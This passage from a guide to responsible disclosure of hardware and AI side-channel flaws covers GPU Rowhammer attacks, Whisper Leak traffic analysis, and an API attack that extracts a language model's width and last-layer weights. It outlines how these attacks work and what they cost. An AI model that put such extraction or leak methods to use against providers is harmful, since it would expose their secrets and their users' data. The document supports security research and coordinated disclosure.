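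The team should normally start with whoever can remove the cause, and tell the other affected parties soon afterwards. Each additional party makes it more likely that the news gets out early, but leaving out the cloud provider can expose its customers for months while the chip maker investigates. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that a program could corrupt other users' data in a GPU's memory. They told Nvidia first, then Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out GPUs.

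A leak sometimes comes from a common practice rather than one product. Whisper Leak, the attack that recognises a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic, works because most services stream their answers, so every provider needed its own fix. McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but they tested 28 models from 11 providers, so the first number may be a mistake.

Reporting flaws to open-source projects takes extra care because many discuss bugs in public. RAPIDS's *Security*, the reporting page for a set of Nvidia's data-science libraries, warns researchers not to describe a vulnerability in a public GitHub issue. It offers a web form, encrypted email and a private GitHub report instead. The Linux kernel has a separate process for hardware flaws, described in its documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. Its hardware security team isn't a formal body and can't sign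 non-disclosure agreements, so it offers companies a memorandum of understanding.

If there are too many parties to manage, the researchers can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and EU countries have national response teams that do similar work.

### What to send

A report should let the vendor's engineers reproduce the leak without asking for more information. Nvidia asks for the product and version, a description of the flaw and its possible harm, and working code with instructions. It also requires researchers to show that the flaw exists in the latest public version. Nvidia may reject a report that lacks any of this.

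A side-channel report needs more detail than an ordinary bug report because the result depends heavily on the test conditions. It should describe the attacker's access, prior knowledge and failed attempts as fully as the paper will. The demonstration shouldn't expose anyone's data. Listing the defences the team tried also saves the vendor from repeating that work.

### Setting a date

An embargo is an agreed period during which nobody publishes. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Praetorian, a security company, uses a common limit of 90 days. If the vendor has stopped responding, Praetorian sends a final reminder. On day 90 it publishes the full report and any demonstration code. It publishes earlier if the vendor releases a fix before then, and may wait longer if the vendor is making progress.

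Nvidia says on its reporting page that a first response takes up to three weeks on average, almost a quarter of a 90-day disclosure period. A good agreement therefore sets dates for the steps before publication, such as confirming the flaw and telling cloud providers.

Any extension to a disclosure deadline should depend on what the vendor will do with the time. The security firm Quarkslab reported flaws in Nvidia's Linux drivers on 18 June 2025, according to a timeline quoted by a forum user, mustache_kimono, in *A kernel stack use-after-free*. Nvidia asked it to wait until mid-January 2026. Quarkslab kept to its deadline of 23 September but offered 30 more days if Nvidia explained which products were affected and whether it would release the fixes separately. The flaws were ordinary software bugs, but the same offer would make sense for a side channel.

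If a company doesn't answer, the researchers should try another contact, send a dated reminder and then turn to a coordinator. One such coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if there is no fix. One company's silence shouldn't delay a warning to other companies' customers, but the researchers can leave out details that would mainly help someone attack the company that hasn't answered.

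### How companies responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and held back their paper until November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after rating it a moderate risk. Some providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. McDonald and Bar Or work at Microsoft, and its security team helped them contact the other providers, which is help that most researchers don't have.

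The five-month embargo gave willing providers time to act, and a longer one would probably have done little to persuade the rest. The paper names the four companies that fixed the leak but not those that refused or stayed silent, so customers of any other provider have to ask whether it has done anything about the leak.

Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's confidential computing and reported all their security findings to the company's security team. The main text of their paper doesn't include dates or Nvidia's response, so a customer can't tell from it whether a server's operator can still read the message headers. The researchers also asked Nvidia to explain why some control registers remain readable in confidential mode. This request is reasonable because outsiders can't judge the risk without knowing what the registers do.

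Nvidia also responded to *Energon*, and Intel to GATEBLEED. A paper should include such responses so readers know whether to expect a fix or protect themselves. For an attack that recovers weights through a sensor beside the chip, the most useful response might be a list of affected products and a plan for the next generation.

### When the chip can't be fixed

A model provider can fix a leak for every customer by padding traffic on its own servers, but a chip maker can't rewire chips it has already sold. It may be able to change the firmware or switch off a feature, but sometimes it can only give advice, as Nvidia did for Rowhammer.

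Rowhammer changes data instead of revealing it, so it isn't a side channel. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and reading one row of cells rapidly can drain charge from the rows next to it until some bits flip. Attackers do use side channels to carry it out, though. In GPUHammer, for example, small delays revealed which addresses lay in the same part of the memory.

Lin and colleagues flipped only eight bits on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flipped bit could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a block of memory and detect two. Error correction slows machine learning by up to 10 per cent.

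Two attacks from the same laboratory followed. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used flipped bits to take over the whole computer, on a GPU with error correction switched off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer and took control of an A6000 with error correction on. Error correction cannot repair two flips in one block, and three can make the GPU "correct" the data to a wrong value.

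| Attack | Report to Nvidia | Nvidia's response | Attack code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | Advisory on 9 July 2025 | Held back until 12 August 2025 |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | Said it might update its advisory | Public |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | Notice on 21 August 2026 | Planned for 15 November 2026 |

*Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a copy of an article in The Register posted by Nussbacher (2025), gives the date of the first advisory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives the dates of the GPUThor notice and code release.

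Nvidia's first advice was correct for the attacks then known, but it held for only about 13 months. The GPUHammer team had warned in 2025 that an attack that caused more bit flips might overwhelm error correction. Researchers who recommend a setting as a defence should therefore state how much stronger an attack would have to be to defeat it.

Many customers couldn't follow the advice to turn on error correction. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out GPUs with it off by default. GPUThor used four GPUs, three of them rented from a cloud provider that gave the researchers no way to turn it on. Only cloud providers can change such settings, which is a strong reason to tell them about a finding during the embargo.

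For GPUThor, Nvidia recommends combining several measures, including error correction, closer monitoring and isolation that limits which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarised Nvidia's notice for its members. It warned that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem and told them to check which GPUs and memory types they had. The flaw had no CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, so an administrator who searches only for those numbers could miss it.

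Nvidia says the isolation can block or substantially limit an attacker's route from the GPU to the rest of the computer. But GPUBreach had already succeeded with standard isolation switched on, and Lin and colleagues also assumed it was on for GPUThor, so administrators need to read the papers as well as the notice.

According to the GPUThor paper, a complete fix needs new memory hardware. An embargo on a hardware flaw may therefore end without a repair, and its main purpose is to give operators time to change settings or move customers onto separate hardware. Delaying publication until every vulnerable chip is out of use would keep the flaw secret for years, during which someone else could find it.

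### "Out of scope"

Nvidia's reporting programme excludes attacks that require physical access to the victim's device. This would probably exclude an attack that uses a sensor inside a smart camera. An attack that uses an antenna on the other side of a wall is less clear, because the attacker never touches the machine. Intel and AMD likewise say they do not promise that their products will prevent the TEE.fail attack.

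Researchers learn from such a reply what the company is willing to fix or pay for, but not whether customers are at risk. The team should ask for the decision in writing, and ask whether the company objects to publication and whether it plans to advise customers. It should then contact others who can still protect against the leak. If a chip maker won't address a leak that attackers need a probe to exploit, for example, a data centre can check its servers for probes, and a camera maker can choose another chip.

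If no fix is coming, researchers have little reason for a long embargo. A few weeks may be enough for operators to tighten physical security. The paper should explain the vendor's position fairly and compare it with what the vendor tells customers.

Researchers should also read a company's disclosure terms before reporting a finding. Anyone who reports through Nvidia's programme agrees not to publish without the company's written permission, and the terms set no deadline for granting it. A university team that needs to publish should settle this before reporting, perhaps by asking Nvidia to agree to a publication date in writing.

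### Asking before the experiment

In some studies, the measurement itself would reveal a company's secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore got OpenAI's approval before attacking its models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They used the public interface rather than a side channel, but getting approval first would also suit side-channel studies.

The attack targets a model's last layer, which turns a hidden list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

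scores = W × hidden list

W is the layer's table of weights, and h is the model's width, part of its architecture. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2, you could build every list of scores by scaling and adding two sufficiently different lists. The researchers collected lists for many prompts and counted how many were independent of one another. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, its true width. The same data also reveals the layer's weights, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation.

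OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only the top five tokens, but users could raise the scores of tokens they chose, so they could work out the remaining scores over many queries. Finding the width of two older models cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and extracting their last layers cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage.

The researchers were more careful with GPT-3.5, which was still in wide use. They measured its width but withheld the number at OpenAI's request. They didn't extract its last layer, only estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one version. They published the widths of ada and babbage because OpenAI had retired those models. They then deleted all the data from the attack and sent advance copies of the paper to every company that might be affected. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

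Without those changes, withholding the width of GPT-3.5 would have achieved little, because anyone could have repeated the measurement for a few hundred dollars.

Asking first also improved the science, because OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and the team didn't have to rely on tests with open models. But it also lets companies decide which models researchers can study. Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models because these were the only commercial models they had permission to attack. One of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind, so a small university group may find it harder to get the same cooperation.

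### Publishing the code

Researchers disagree most about whether to release working code. Those in favour argue that others can't check a result without it. For its 2025 conference, USENIX expected authors to share code and data by default and to explain any exceptions. Missing data causes similar problems. Qaiss and colleagues, for example, could only estimate the noise in BarraCUDA's recordings. Companies can also use published code to test their own systems. McDonald and Bar Or released the programs that record traffic, train the classifiers and simulate defences, so a provider can measure how much its padding helps.

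Carlini and colleagues add that a flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it. Another group had independently found the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests attackers could have found it too.

The case for restraint is strongest when the attack needs only software and the hardware has no fix. Someone who downloads the attack code can use it on any vulnerable machine where they can run a program, possibly for years. GPUThor also cut the time needed to take over a computer from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method to 1.1 minutes, according to The Next Web.

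Code for analysing power traces or radio recordings is less dangerous by itself, because the attacker still has to get a sensor near the right machine and make good recordings, which is often the difficult part of the attack. Researchers can therefore usually release their analysis code and their traces of open models, while leaving out details that are useful only for attacking a particular product.

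There are several choices between releasing everything and releasing nothing:

| Choice | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code for open models only | An analysis program without classifiers trained on a commercial service | Others can adapt it |
| Delayed release | GPUThor's code, planned for 82 days after the paper | Hardware may still have no fix |
| Access on request | Code for vendors and researchers who explain their purpose | Someone has to judge the requests, and copies can spread |
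| Redacted details | The width of GPT-3.5, or the names of GPUBreach's two cloud providers | Others may be able to work them out |

Delayed release is the best default for software attacks on shared hardware if operators can do something useful in the meantime. The researchers should announce the release date so operators can plan for it. Access on request suits data that could expose someone, but the team needs written criteria for granting access and someone to answer requests after the students graduate, or the data will soon become unavailable.

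Withholding code delays attackers less if the paper explains every step, particularly now that AI models can write much of the missing program. Researchers therefore also have to decide what to withhold from the paper's text. To judge the risk, readers need the principle behind the attack, the conditions it requires and the results, but they rarely need the exact settings for attacking a named service.

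### Vendors' duties and rewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to deal with vulnerabilities. The reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

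A researcher's private report doesn't trigger this deadline, because the rule covers only flaws that malicious attackers are already using. That makes the rule less useful for side channels, since a passive observer may leave no evidence. The manufacturer of a leaking camera chip might never learn that someone had used the leak.

Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a policy for coordinated disclosure, a contact address for reports and a process for fixing flaws without delay. If they find a flaw in another company's component, they will also have to report it to that company. A chatbot that runs only on its provider's servers generally falls outside the Act, so these duties will help more with chips and devices than with leaks like Whisper Leak.

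Rewards for side-channel findings vary widely. In 2018, after researchers discovered the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, Intel offered up to $250,000 for new side channels. Google paid the GPUBreach team $600. Nvidia's programme for all its products pays nothing but offers public credit, and the chip maker Cerebras has no public bounty programme. For some of this research, the main rewards are therefore the publication and a safer product.

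Google's 2023 reward criteria for AI products accepted attacks that extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, but not attacks that produce only an approximate copy. An imperfect reconstruction like ModelSpy's might therefore not qualify, even if it were useful to a competitor.

A company's promise not to treat good-faith research as an attack, called a safe harbour, can matter more than money. Nvidia says it doesn't consider testing unauthorised if the researcher follows its terms. Those terms don't mention side channels by name, but they forbid high-frequency scanning and anything that could slow down services, which a program that constantly times its memory reads might do. Before starting, a team should describe its method to the company and ask whether the promise covers it. A model developer's promise also doesn't bind the cloud provider whose servers the developer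 rents.

### A checklist for the research team

1. Before the first measurement, find each company's reporting contact and read its terms on publication.
2. If the result could reveal a company's secret, get written approval and agree on which values to withhold.
3. List everyone who could reduce the risk, including the operators of affected hardware.
4. Send a report that engineers can reproduce, with invented data and an exact account of what the attacker needs.
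5. Propose a publication date in the first message, and grant extensions only for specific work.
6. Keep a dated record of every message, and turn to a coordinator if a company stops answering.
7. Decide separately what to do with the paper, the code, the traces and any trained classifiers.
8. Tell customers what they can do on the day of publication, even if there is no fix.
9. State in the paper whom the team told, when, and how they responded.
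10. Delete any secrets and sensitive traces on the agreed date, and confirm this to the company.
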